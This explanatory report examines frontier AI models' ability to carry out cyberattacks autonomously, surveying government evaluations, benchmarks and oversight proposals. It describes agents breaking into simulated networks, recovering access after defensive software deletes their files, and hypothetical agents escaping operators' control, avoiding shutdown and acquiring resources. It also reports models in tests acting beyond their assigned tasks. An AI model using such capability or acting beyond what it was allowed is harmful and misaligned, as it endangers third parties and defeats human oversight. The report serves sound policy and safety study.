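# Autonomous cyberattack capability as a reason for government oversight of frontier AI models

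## What an autonomous cyberattack is, and what oversight would cover

An autonomous cyberattack is an intrusion into a computer system in which an AI agent receives only a goal, such as copying a company's customer records, and chooses and carries out the steps itself. The agent normally runs on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models for general use, so the model that breaks into a test network may be the same one customers use to write software or summarise contracts. Frontier models can now break into simulated company networks without human help, and several have entered real systems during tests. Officials, legislators and some AI companies cite this ability when they argue that developers should have to report to the government, or let it examine a model before release.

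### The stages of an intrusion

Harrow Freight is an invented haulage company with 400 employees, a website where customers book lorries, and a database of those customers' addresses and bank details. A criminal group wants to steal the database and demand money for not publishing it.

The group first finds out who works at Harrow, what software the booking site runs on, and which machines can be reached from the public internet. Security specialists call this reconnaissance. To get in, the group might trick a booking clerk into giving up a password or use a flaw in the website. It then has only the limited rights of one clerk or one web server, and the clerk cannot read the bank details. So the group tries to gain privileges, meaning the rights of an administrator, and moves through the network from machine to machine until it finds one that can open the database. It then copies the records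 and perhaps encrypts Harrow's files so that the company cannot work.

Professionals use a finer breakdown, such as MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods with 14 steps. *Hacking with AI*, a 2024 study from DFRLab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, condensed these into five groups. One group is evading defences, which an intruder has to consider throughout. According to figures from the security firms CrowdStrike and Sophos, intruders take about 48 minutes on average to get from the first machine to a second, about 11 hours from first access to an attempt on the system that controls everyone's accounts, and about three days to get data out.

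The flaw in Harrow's website is a vulnerability, which means a weakness in software or configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method or program for using a vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit are separate skills, and many flaws never get an exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it. Harrow can protect itself against a known flaw by installing an update, but a zero-day has no update to install.

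Because each stage depends on the one before, a model can do well on every skill separately and still fail to complete an attack. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of getting through each of five stages. If the stages are independent and it gets one try at each, it reaches the goal about 33% of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). If its success rate per stage rises to 95%, it reaches the goal about 77% of the time. Modest gains in reliability can therefore produce large gains in completed attacks. Real agents can also retry with little effort, though every failed attempt gives Harrow's staff another chance to notice.

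### From advice to execution

Hackers have used automated tools for decades. A vulnerability scanner, for example, checks a network for known flaws and lists what it finds, and a person decides what to do next. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes such tools as passive instruments of the operator's intent, and contrasts them with AI agents that reason and change tactics over many steps. Such an agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools. It issues a command, reads the result, and chooses the next command, continuing until it finishes or gives up. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses the OECD's definition of autonomy, which is the ability to operate without human intervention or guidance.

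How much of an attack the AI performs varies a great deal, and three grades are enough for most purposes.

**Advice.** The model answers questions or writes snippets of code, and a human hacker does everything else. In June 2023, DFRLab tested this with four people, three of whom had never written code, who played beginners' hacking games with help from either ChatGPT or a search engine. DFRLab concluded that the model helped novices produce working code and commands faster, but that they were poorly equipped to spot its false answers. A test of four people with a 2023 model proves little about today's models, but it does show that advice is inherently limited by what the person can do with it.

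**Execution under human direction.** The agent runs the commands while a person picks the targets, sets the direction and steps in when something goes wrong. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes two campaigns from 2025 that show how wide this grade is. A criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, and stayed heavily involved throughout. A Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work of an espionage campaign.

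In **execution from a goal alone**, someone tells an agent to obtain Harrow's customer database and comes back later. The agent does the reconnaissance, chooses how to get in, recovers from its own mistakes and decides when it has finished. Only this grade is an autonomous cyberattack in the strict sense.

Writers use the word "autonomous" loosely. Jackson and colleagues treat the espionage campaign as the arrival of autonomous AI agents, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, classes it as semi-autonomous because people intervened at the critical decision points. The second description is more useful for thinking about oversight. Even a 10% human share of the work can include choosing the victim and deciding whether to go further, and an attacker who must make those choices can run only as many attacks as he has attention for. If those choices no longer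 need a person, the number of attacks depends on computing power instead. The same report found no reports of a fully autonomous attack in the real world, and attributed this to failures such as agents issuing irrelevant commands and losing track of what they had already done. Tests and accidents in the following months made much of this assessment out of date.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) uses a finer scale, adapted from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Its six levels run from no tools at all to a system that handles every security task in all conditions without a human, which the paper calls aspirational. That is a much higher standard than an autonomous cyberattack, for which a system only has to carry out one intrusion after being given one goal. People who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about whether autonomous hacking exists, because they apply different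 standards.

The grade also affects what a developer can do about misuse. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and access rules that restrict harmful use of a model. They work poorly on isolated requests because, as DFRLab pointed out, code or text that helps a hacker closely resembles what an honest user asks for. Harrow's security staff might ask a model to look for flaws in the booking site in the same words as the criminals. An agent that carries out a whole intrusion leaves a longer record on the developer's servers, which gives the developer more evidence of misuse. None of this applies to an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, because the attacker can run it on his own machines, where the developer can't monitor it.

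### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

Staying inside a well-defended network for months, while its owners hunt for the intruder, takes abilities beyond those needed to break into Harrow over a weekend. Since March 2026 some researchers have used the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", or HACCAs, for AI systems that could do this without continuous human supervision. They set the minimum at the level of an organised criminal group with roughly ten experienced hackers working for several months and up to $1 million to spend. That is the third of five levels on a RAND Corporation scale. The top level is a leading state's highest-priority operation, with up to 1,000 people and $1 billion.

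An autonomous cyberattack requires two sets of abilities. Offensive skill covers the intrusion itself, from finding a way in to moving through the network and staying hidden there. Operational ability covers what keeps the attack going, which includes setting up the machines the agent runs on, coordinating many copies of it, obtaining money and computing power, avoiding shutdown, and adapting as the defenders respond. Human hacking groups need both too, though outsiders seldom think of renting servers as part of hacking. A model could be excellent at breaking into networks and still depend on a person to pay for its servers. Most tests of hacking ability measure offensive skill, so a high score is weak evidence that a model could run a campaign by itself.

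A state or a criminal gang could use a HACCA to do the work of many operators at once, without tiring. A HACCA could also escape its operators' control and become an attacker in its own right, because its goals diverged from theirs, an adversary hijacked it, or many agents interacted in ways nobody foresaw. Loss of control is the more speculative danger, and the people who describe it do not expect it of early systems. It matters for policy because rules about who may use a model would not stop the model from misbehaving in its developer's own laboratory.

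To estimate the timing, the researchers used a rough threshold of a system that succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a human expert a month. Extending the trends available to them in early 2026, they estimated that AI would reach this threshold between 2028 and 2030. They called this a naive extrapolation and warned that a month might be too low a threshold.

### Forms of oversight

People who call for "oversight" of frontier models may mean very different things.

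The lightest form of oversight is a reporting duty, a legal obligation to give government information about a model, its tests or incidents involving it. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order, since revoked, that imposed such a duty on developers of models that could seriously threaten national security, for example by enabling automated hacking. A reporting duty prevents nothing by itself, but officials who know what exists can warn the operators of power grids and hospitals, or ask for stronger powers.

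In pre-release review, the government or evaluators it recognises examine a model before the developer releases it. If the reviewers have no veto, the developer may release the model regardless of what they find. Review can still help, because the developer may repair weak safeguards before release and software makers can use the delay to fix flaws in their products. The current American arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no veto. Under an executive order of June 2026, participating developers give the government access to the most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive them.

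Licensing and blocking powers are the strongest forms of oversight. Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until the state approves it. Under a blocking power, the developer may release the model unless officials intervene. If officials are undecided or too busy to review a model, it therefore stays unreleased under licensing but can be released under a blocking power.

All these schemes need a rule for deciding which models to examine, since nobody proposes to examine every chatbot. A compute threshold covers models trained with more than a set amount of computation. It is easy to check but is a poor measure of hacking ability. A capability threshold is based on how a model performs in tests, which is closer to the real concern, but somebody has to design the tests and judge the results. AI companies already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies, but these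 involve different degrees of AI involvement. In the versions that Jackson and colleagues compared, Amazon's threshold covers a model that would help a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. OpenAI's highest level covers, among other things, a model that can devise and execute novel attacks on well-protected targets "given only a high-level desired goal". A model could reach Amazon's threshold long before OpenAI's highest level. Jackson and colleagues complain that such thresholds are mostly not based on specific accounts of how harm would occur.

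Three public bodies come up repeatedly in this debate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the science department, tests leading models before and after release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as hacking, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. The page's title is the center's new official name. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is the national authority on defending networks and publishes assessments of how AI changes the threat.

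### The argument in five premises

The case for oversight on the ground of hacking ability runs as follows:

1. Frontier models have the ability to carry out cyberattacks autonomously, or nearly so.
2. That ability is growing fast.
3. The harm from its misuse or malfunction would fall on third parties.
4. Developers, left to themselves, will not manage the danger adequately.
5. The state can manage it better.

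Each premise could be false even if the others are true. The first would be false if test results did not carry over to real networks. The February safety report gives the cautionary example of an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a hacking competition for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. Tests can also underestimate a model if testers do not draw out everything it can do.

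Much of the urgency in the debate comes from the premise that models are getting better at hacking, which is separate from whether they can already do it. If models could already hack but had stopped improving, legislators could take their time and software makers could catch up.

The third is less secure than it first appears. Neither Harrow nor the customers whose bank details leaked had bought the model that attacked the company or had any say in its release. But the same ability helps defenders find and repair flaws, and third parties might gain more from that than they lose from attacks. As of February, the evidence could not show whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks.

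Developers have reasons to be careful, including their reputation and their customers' fear of being hacked. They set thresholds, block accounts and submit models for testing, though no law requires it. The fourth premise is that these voluntary measures are not enough, because each company sets its own thresholds and competes with others that may set looser ones. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration had not explained how it would monitor the result, according to Garance Burke's Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

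Even someone who accepts all of that may doubt the fifth premise, which may hold in some countries and not in others. AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI has $10 million, and in November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The June order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard for a dangerous model and decide which models meet it. Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that no outsider could catch a mistake. The competence officials need depends on the form of oversight. For a reporting scheme, they must be able to read and act on what companies send them, but to block a model they must judge it correctly, perhaps within weeks, when even its makers do not fully understand the technology.

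## Tests on simulated company networks

Most of the evidence that frontier models can carry out cyberattacks on their own comes from tests, because criminals seldom publish their methods and outsiders cannot count failed attempts. In a test, evaluators choose what a model starts with, record the commands it issues, and repeat the attempt to see how often it works. AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. It first questioned chatbots, then set puzzles with a definite answer, and now has agents attack whole simulated networks.

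### Capture-the-flag tasks

A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking puzzle. The evaluators set up a small target, such as one website or program, and hide a string of characters (the flag) where only someone who had broken in could read it. A puzzle based on Harrow Freight might be a copy of its booking site with a single flaw and a flag hidden among the customer records. The model works until it submits the right string, gives up, or reaches the limit on how much text it may read and write. A program can mark each attempt without human judgement by comparing the submitted string with the flag. A model's score is the share of its attempts that find the flag.

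AISI's suite has 95 of these tasks at four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. They test skills such as cryptography, attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without seeing its source code). According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, the best models solved most of them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the expert-level scores as 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

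The difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is too small to show which is better. All four scores match whole numbers of successes out of 105 attempts (75, 72, 55 and 51). AISI normally runs its harder puzzles five times, so the test may have consisted of 21 tasks tried five times each. If so, GPT-5.5 captured three more flags than Mythos Preview, and the standard error on each score, a usual measure of sampling noise, would be between four and ten percentage points, depending on how far repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together. In April 2026 AISI reported a score of 73% for Mythos Preview, which is further from the model's score here than GPT-5.5's score is. The 16-point difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 is more likely to be real.

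One weakness of puzzles as a measure of autonomous attack is that each tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real intrusion requires dozens of steps across many machines and can take skilled people days or weeks. AISI gave this as its reason for building whole networks.

The other weakness is that the best models can now solve nearly all the puzzles. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a tight limit on text, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. If two models both pass a test, it cannot show which is better or how much the next model improves on them.

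### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A cyber range is a simulated network on which attacks can run safely from start to finish. It has many machines, user accounts and internal services, and the agent has to find its own way through them. Evaluators divide the attack into steps and count how many the agent completes. They also count the runs in which it reaches the final goal.

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The network is small and weakly defended, the agent starts with access to it, and the designers planted a route for the agent to find. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in that comparison, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

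Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", AISI's other range at the time. This range centres on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery in places such as factories and power stations. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result gave little information about its ability to attack operational technology.

Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, making it the first model to complete both. AISI concluded that ability can jump substantially between versions of one model, without a new release. Officials who examine a model only once could miss such a jump. A review of the first version Anthropic sent would have missed the first successful attack on Cooling Tower.

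Published counts for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones differ. Digital Watch, summarising AISI's evaluation of the model, reported 2 complete runs out of 10. AISI later reported 3 out of 10 without explaining the change. The later figure is probably the one to use, though a difference of one run matters little. On either count, GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, and it came from a different company from the first. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming, so developers need not train for it explicitly. If AISI is right, a company can't prevent its models from gaining this ability by leaving hacking out of their training.

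Small gains in reliability matter much more over 32 steps than over the five stages of the Harrow attack. If the steps are again independent, with one try at each, an agent with 95% reliability per step finishes all 32 about 19% of the time (0.95 to the 32nd power). With 99% reliability, it finishes about 72% of the time. A completion rate of 3 in 10 corresponds to about 96.3% reliability per step, and 6 in 10 to about 98.4%. The newer Mythos Preview could therefore have doubled its completion rate by cutting its failure rate per step from about 3.7% to about 1.6%.

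Real runs do not follow this model exactly. Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in its ten attempts. The three complete runs account for 96 of those, which leaves an average of about 18 steps for each of the seven failures. If every step had been equally hard, the failed runs would have ended after about 12 steps on average. So the difficulty seems to be concentrated in a few steps, most of them well into the attack. An agent that learns to get past one of these may go from never finishing to finishing often. The average number of steps is therefore a more useful early warning than the number of complete runs, which can stay at zero and then rise suddenly.

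Ranges vary widely in difficulty. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), an academic collection of security tests, includes ranges on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time. AISI ran the same model on The Last Ones up to 20 times, and it never finished. In the autumn of 2025, a reader's estimate of how close models were to reliable network attacks could therefore have depended on which result they had read.

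### Zero Energy

After an AI model completed The Last Ones, AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest so far, "Zero Energy", took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate areas, for corporate users, network management and research, each with its own system of accounts. Administrators must use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and the machines run software that detects and blocks malicious programs. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture.

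Zero Energy differs from The Last Ones mainly in that nobody planted a way in. When designers plant a route, they know before the test that the attack is possible and how it can be done, and an agent can do well by recognising the kinds of weakness that designers like to plant. AISI used Zero Energy to find out whether a model could discover a route through a network that experts had tried to make secure (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). There might have been no route, in which case failure would have been the correct result for every model.

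AISI tested three OpenAI models. Each agent started on a machine that could reach the network, without login details or internet access. Its only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research area's Windows systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time, though AISI notes that more time, a larger budget or different prompts might have changed that.

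GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months some newspapers compared with this run was the time people spent building the range, not attacking it. In the RAND-based scale described earlier, the lowest budget for a highly autonomous hacking system was up to $1 million, which would pay for nearly 6,000 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. An attacker with access to such a model would therefore be limited far more by the number of worthwhile targets with networks of this kind than by the cost of computing.

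AISI also reported that on Zero Energy, both Astra models formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI called this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it on any of its earlier ranges, where agents had mostly applied known techniques. The finding weakens the common reassurance that models can only repeat attacks they have read about. A company that has fixed every known vulnerability could still be at risk from an attacker that looks for new ones.

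AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help, by routes that nobody had intended. AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. It hasn't yet tested other companies' models on the new range, so the result does not show that OpenAI is ahead.

### How much the results prove

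Ten or twelve runs are a small sample. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were 74%, it would succeed twelve times in a row about 2.7% of the time (0.74 to the 12th power), which is unlikely but just within the 95% confidence limit. The table gives the range of true success rates compatible with each result at that confidence level.

| Range | Model | Complete runs | Compatible success rates |
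|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (AISI's later count) | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

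The two results for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones are weak evidence of improvement on their own, because two equally able models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more plausible. Chance cannot explain the difference on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and the Astra models succeeded in every completed run.

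The more serious problem is that every run took place on the same network, and adding runs there would not solve it. Twelve successes are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break Zero Energy, but they are weak evidence about how many of the world's company networks it could break, because the sample is one network, or three if the older ranges count. Harrow Freight may have a weakness that Zero Energy lacks, or it may by luck have none of the weaknesses that the model found in Zero Energy.

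AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra through OpenAI's website, where the safeguards would have to fail first. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told the Guardian it had launched the model with tighter restrictions on riskier security help than the version AISI tested. Testing without safeguards is still the right way to learn what the safeguards have to prevent and what a thief who stole the model might be able to do. It is also relevant to models used inside the developer's laboratory, which may not run under the same restrictions as the public product. A government needs to test the safeguards separately to find out whether the public is safe from misuse.

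Zero Energy also had no team of people or AI systems watching for the intruder and responding, only protective software that worked automatically. At a company with a good security team, staff could have disconnected machines or reset passwords during the attack, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would have given them more than 15 hours to do so. The test does not show whether the model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage. The Last Ones was easier still, because an agent there was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The lack of defenders makes these tests less realistic for a bank, which employs people to watch its network at night, than for a haulage company with 400 employees, which may have nobody watching on a Sunday.

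A configuration mistake in Zero Energy also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the network's outward-facing machines. They still had no passwords, but AISI compares their position to that of an attacker with a foothold inside the network. The mistake removed most of a stage that The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had skipped by design, so none of the three ranges offers good evidence that a model can break into a company from the public internet. AISI plans to test initial entry separately in its next version, starting some runs outside the network and others from a foothold inside.

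Zero Energy differs from a real company in other ways. It is smaller than most corporate networks and runs entirely on its own machines, which AISI calls unusual because most organisations rely on cloud services. It has no real users, so an agent cannot trick an employee into giving up a password, and it lacks the forgotten old systems that accumulate in a real company. Not all of these differences make the range easier, since a smaller network gives an attacker less to search but also fewer ways in. Some other choices did favour the models. Zorz lists a built-in Windows protection that AISI had to turn off because it worked badly in the simulation, and software that lacked the latest security updates.

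Evaluators also need to check how a model reached its goal before they count a success, because agents in several organisations' evaluations have taken actions their operators did not intend (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

Responding to doubts about its tests, AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could each have improved its performance, and AISI did not try to find the upper limit. AISI also says the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the two Astra models, a level of cyber risk OpenAI had not assigned to GPT-5.6 Sol.

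The reply is sound for the models' ability on that network, but not for defended networks. GPT-6.2 Astra did break Zero Energy, and a better set-up could only have made it faster or cheaper. Weak prompts and small budgets make a model look less capable than it is, while missing defenders and a head start make the target easier than it should be. No one has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger, so the 100% success rate on Zero Energy can't be treated as a minimum for the success rate against a bank.

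### AgentCyberRange

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an academic project from Fudan University in Shanghai, tries to fill some of these gaps with eight test networks that other researchers can download and run. The networks contain 156 machines in total. Only 43 are on a route through a network, and the other 113 are decoys, so an agent must decide where to spend its time, as it would in a real company. In some networks, software removes malicious files, or machines restart during the attack and cut off an intruder who has not prepared for a restart. In others, an AI agent plays the defender and reacts to suspicious behaviour such as repeated failed logins.

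The evaluation software checks for markers on each machine to establish whether the agent has taken control of it, and some markers are stored where only an administrator can reach them. Unlike AISI's measure of complete runs, this scoring gives partial credit, so an agent that captures a third of the targets gets about a third of the credit.

GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, did best of the six systems tested, achieving an average of 31.7% of the goals inside the networks. Claude Opus 4.7 achieved 15.0%, not counting 12 trials that the researchers excluded because it refused on safety grounds to continue. Results varied widely from run to run. GPT-5.5 failed to break into one vulnerable service with a standard tool, but in another attempt it wrote its own exploit and got in. The best agents took over almost everything in some networks but got no further than the first machine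 in others.

The agents' failures looked more like a beginner's carelessness than a lack of technical skill. Agents spent much of their effort on machines that had no weakness. After breaking into a company's internal wiki, they did not search it properly for passwords that would have opened the next system. An agent designed for security testing failed on the same cases. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 concrete hints about the weaknesses, its score rose to 46.3%. This fits AISI's point that a knowledgeable person could get more out of an agent by steering it, and it is a reason to worry about human attackers with AI help even where agents cannot carry out attacks on their own.

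The project also tested the first break-in, which AISI's ranges have mostly left out. The researchers gave the agents 15 real web applications containing a total of 110 known flaws. GPT-5.5 found and exploited 16.1% of the flaws in an average attempt. Its success rate fell from 35% for flaws two interactions away from the starting page to 11% for those six away. The 16.1% average understates the danger, because an attacker may need only one flaw, and over three attempts GPT-5.5 exploited at least one in 12 of the 15 applications. However, not every flaw gives control of the server behind the website.

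Simple automatic blocking often failed to stop the agents, because when protective software deleted a malicious file, they could alter the file and recover their access. But they repeatedly set off honeypots, fake systems designed to raise an alarm when someone touches them, and left traces in the logs that a competent security team would notice. Liu and colleagues concluded that the systems they tested could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish.

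That conclusion applies to GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries, and it no longer described the best models by the time the Astra models beat Zero Energy. AgentCyberRange also ended each task after two hours, while GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run on Zero Energy took more than four hours. An agent that needs a day to break into a network would score poorly under that limit but could still be very dangerous. AgentCyberRange does not cover phishing, attacks on cloud accounts or attacks on Windows networks like the one Zero Energy simulates, so the two tests have little overlap.

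The main advantage of Liu and colleagues' benchmark for policy is that outsiders can check it. The networks and scoring software are published, so a regulator, a rival company or a sceptical academic can repeat the test on a new model and see whether the result holds. Liu and colleagues describe AISI's work on The Last Ones as a measurement study rather than an open benchmark that others can run. However, once the networks and solutions are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, and a high score may then show only that a model has seen the answers.

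## Finding flaws in real software, for attack and for defence

Finding zero-days in real software is stronger evidence of a model's skill than solving puzzles, because the model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody has found yet, and no test designer planted it. People have usually searched a widely used program for years, so a new flaw in it is one that they all missed. If the model also produces a working exploit, that proves the flaw is real.

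Discovering a zero-day is also dangerous in itself. If Harrow Freight keeps its customer records in a popular database program, a zero-day in that program endangers Harrow and every other company that uses it. By contrast, a route through an invented network such as Zero Energy is useless to a criminal. But using a zero-day is only one part of an attack.

### One skill, two uses

Attackers and defenders both have to find a flaw before they can exploit or repair it. Both read the code, guess where it might fail, and feed it unusual input to see whether it breaks. Building an exploit can also help defenders, because the maintainers responsible for a program's code receive many doubtful reports, and a working demonstration shows them which ones are real and urgent. Attackers and defenders act differently only afterwards, when the attacker keeps the flaw secret and the defender reports it.

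A developer therefore can't remove the offensive skill from a model and keep the defensive one. It can only restrict who uses the skill and how much the model will do for them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model would review and patch code for ordinary users at its launch in September 2026 but would refuse to write demonstration exploits. OpenAI planned to relax this restriction later for defenders in its Daybreak access programme. Until then, an honest maintainer without special access had to write demonstration exploits by hand.

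### FrontierCyber

OpenAI had Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol before the launch. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each has an objective that testers can verify, such as altering a text message on an up-to-date phone, and none has a planted flaw or a prepared route to the objective. Some challenges require finding a new flaw (a zero-day), while others can be solved by exploiting a known flaw in a realistic configuration.

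Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the success rates by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. People's expectations of difficulty are evidently a poor guide to how well a model will do, which is one reason for caution about the zero for elite challenges at the bottom of the table. Another is that there are only seven elite challenges, so even when a model fails them all, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate extends up to 41%.

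One of Astra's zero-days was in a widely deployed open-source database. Anyone who could reach a vulnerable server over the network could have used it to run commands there, and the latest release had the same flaw. Astra also broke into the part of a common browser that runs the code in web pages. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines such code, so a real attacker would have needed another flaw to get through it. If the two models had cost the same per unit of text, each of Astra's successes would have cost about a third as much as Sol's.

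The ability to evade detection hardly changed. In Irregular's tests, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%, which is somewhat reassuring for companies that monitor their networks.

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its protections in place, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's own experts did. They gave Astra the source code of a browser, web access, and up to 64 subordinate agents, and supervised it only for safety and to check the results. It found several zero-days and broke through the sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this version lacked some of the normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the official release. In a separate test, it took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control.

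The two sets of results are compatible, because Irregular tested different targets and gave the agents no access to the public internet. Together they suggest that whether a model fails against a hardened target can depend on how much help and time the testers allow. OpenAI has withheld the names of the products while their users may still be at risk, so outsiders can't yet check its account. The finding put Astra in OpenAI's Critical category, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. That gave OpenAI a reason not to exaggerate the finding, although the result also makes the model look capable.

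### ExploitBench and newer flaws

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, the step after discovery. Its 41 flaws are all in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw, the patch that repaired it, and both the vulnerable and the repaired program, but no example of an attack. It gets partial credit for up to 16 signs of progress, and full credit if it manages to run code of its choice in any of five attempts.

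This is close to what real attackers do, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. When the makers of Harrow's database release an update, an attacker can compare it with the old version and attack any company that hasn't installed it. The faster an attacker can write an exploit, the less time Harrow has to install the update.

Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the old flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different V8 flaw from 2024, and exploited that instead. OpenAI then assembled 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on these and Sol scored 5.5%.

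Memory probably explains some of the drop from 100% to 39%, but two other differences matter. The newer set includes official Chrome releases, and OpenAI notes that some flaws in the set may not permit full control, so a perfect score may be impossible. The scoring also seems stricter. Sol's score rose to 11.5% when OpenAI loosened a limit on the number of steps, and all three scores on the newer set match whole numbers of successes out of 200. That would fit an average over ten attempts at each flaw, whereas the standard benchmark takes the best of five. A model that succeeds in 39% of single attempts would succeed at least once in five about 92% of the time if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.61⁵). Attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, so the comparable figure lies between 39% and 92%. Without the exact figure, it is unclear how much of the perfect score came from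 memory.

Comparing the two models is more useful. On the standard set, Astra's score was about 1.3 times Sol's. On the newer flaws, it was more than three times as high, even against Sol's better result. An official who followed only the public benchmark would have underestimated the improvement. Astra also discovered two zero-days during this test and used them in its exploits, although the task was to exploit flaws it had been given.

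### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing the model's dual-use nature and its ability to develop exploits, according to IBRS's *VENDORiQ*. On 7 April it started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the model so that they can repair important software before attackers have a similar model. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined. 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026) reports that Anthropic initially committed $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations for open-source security.

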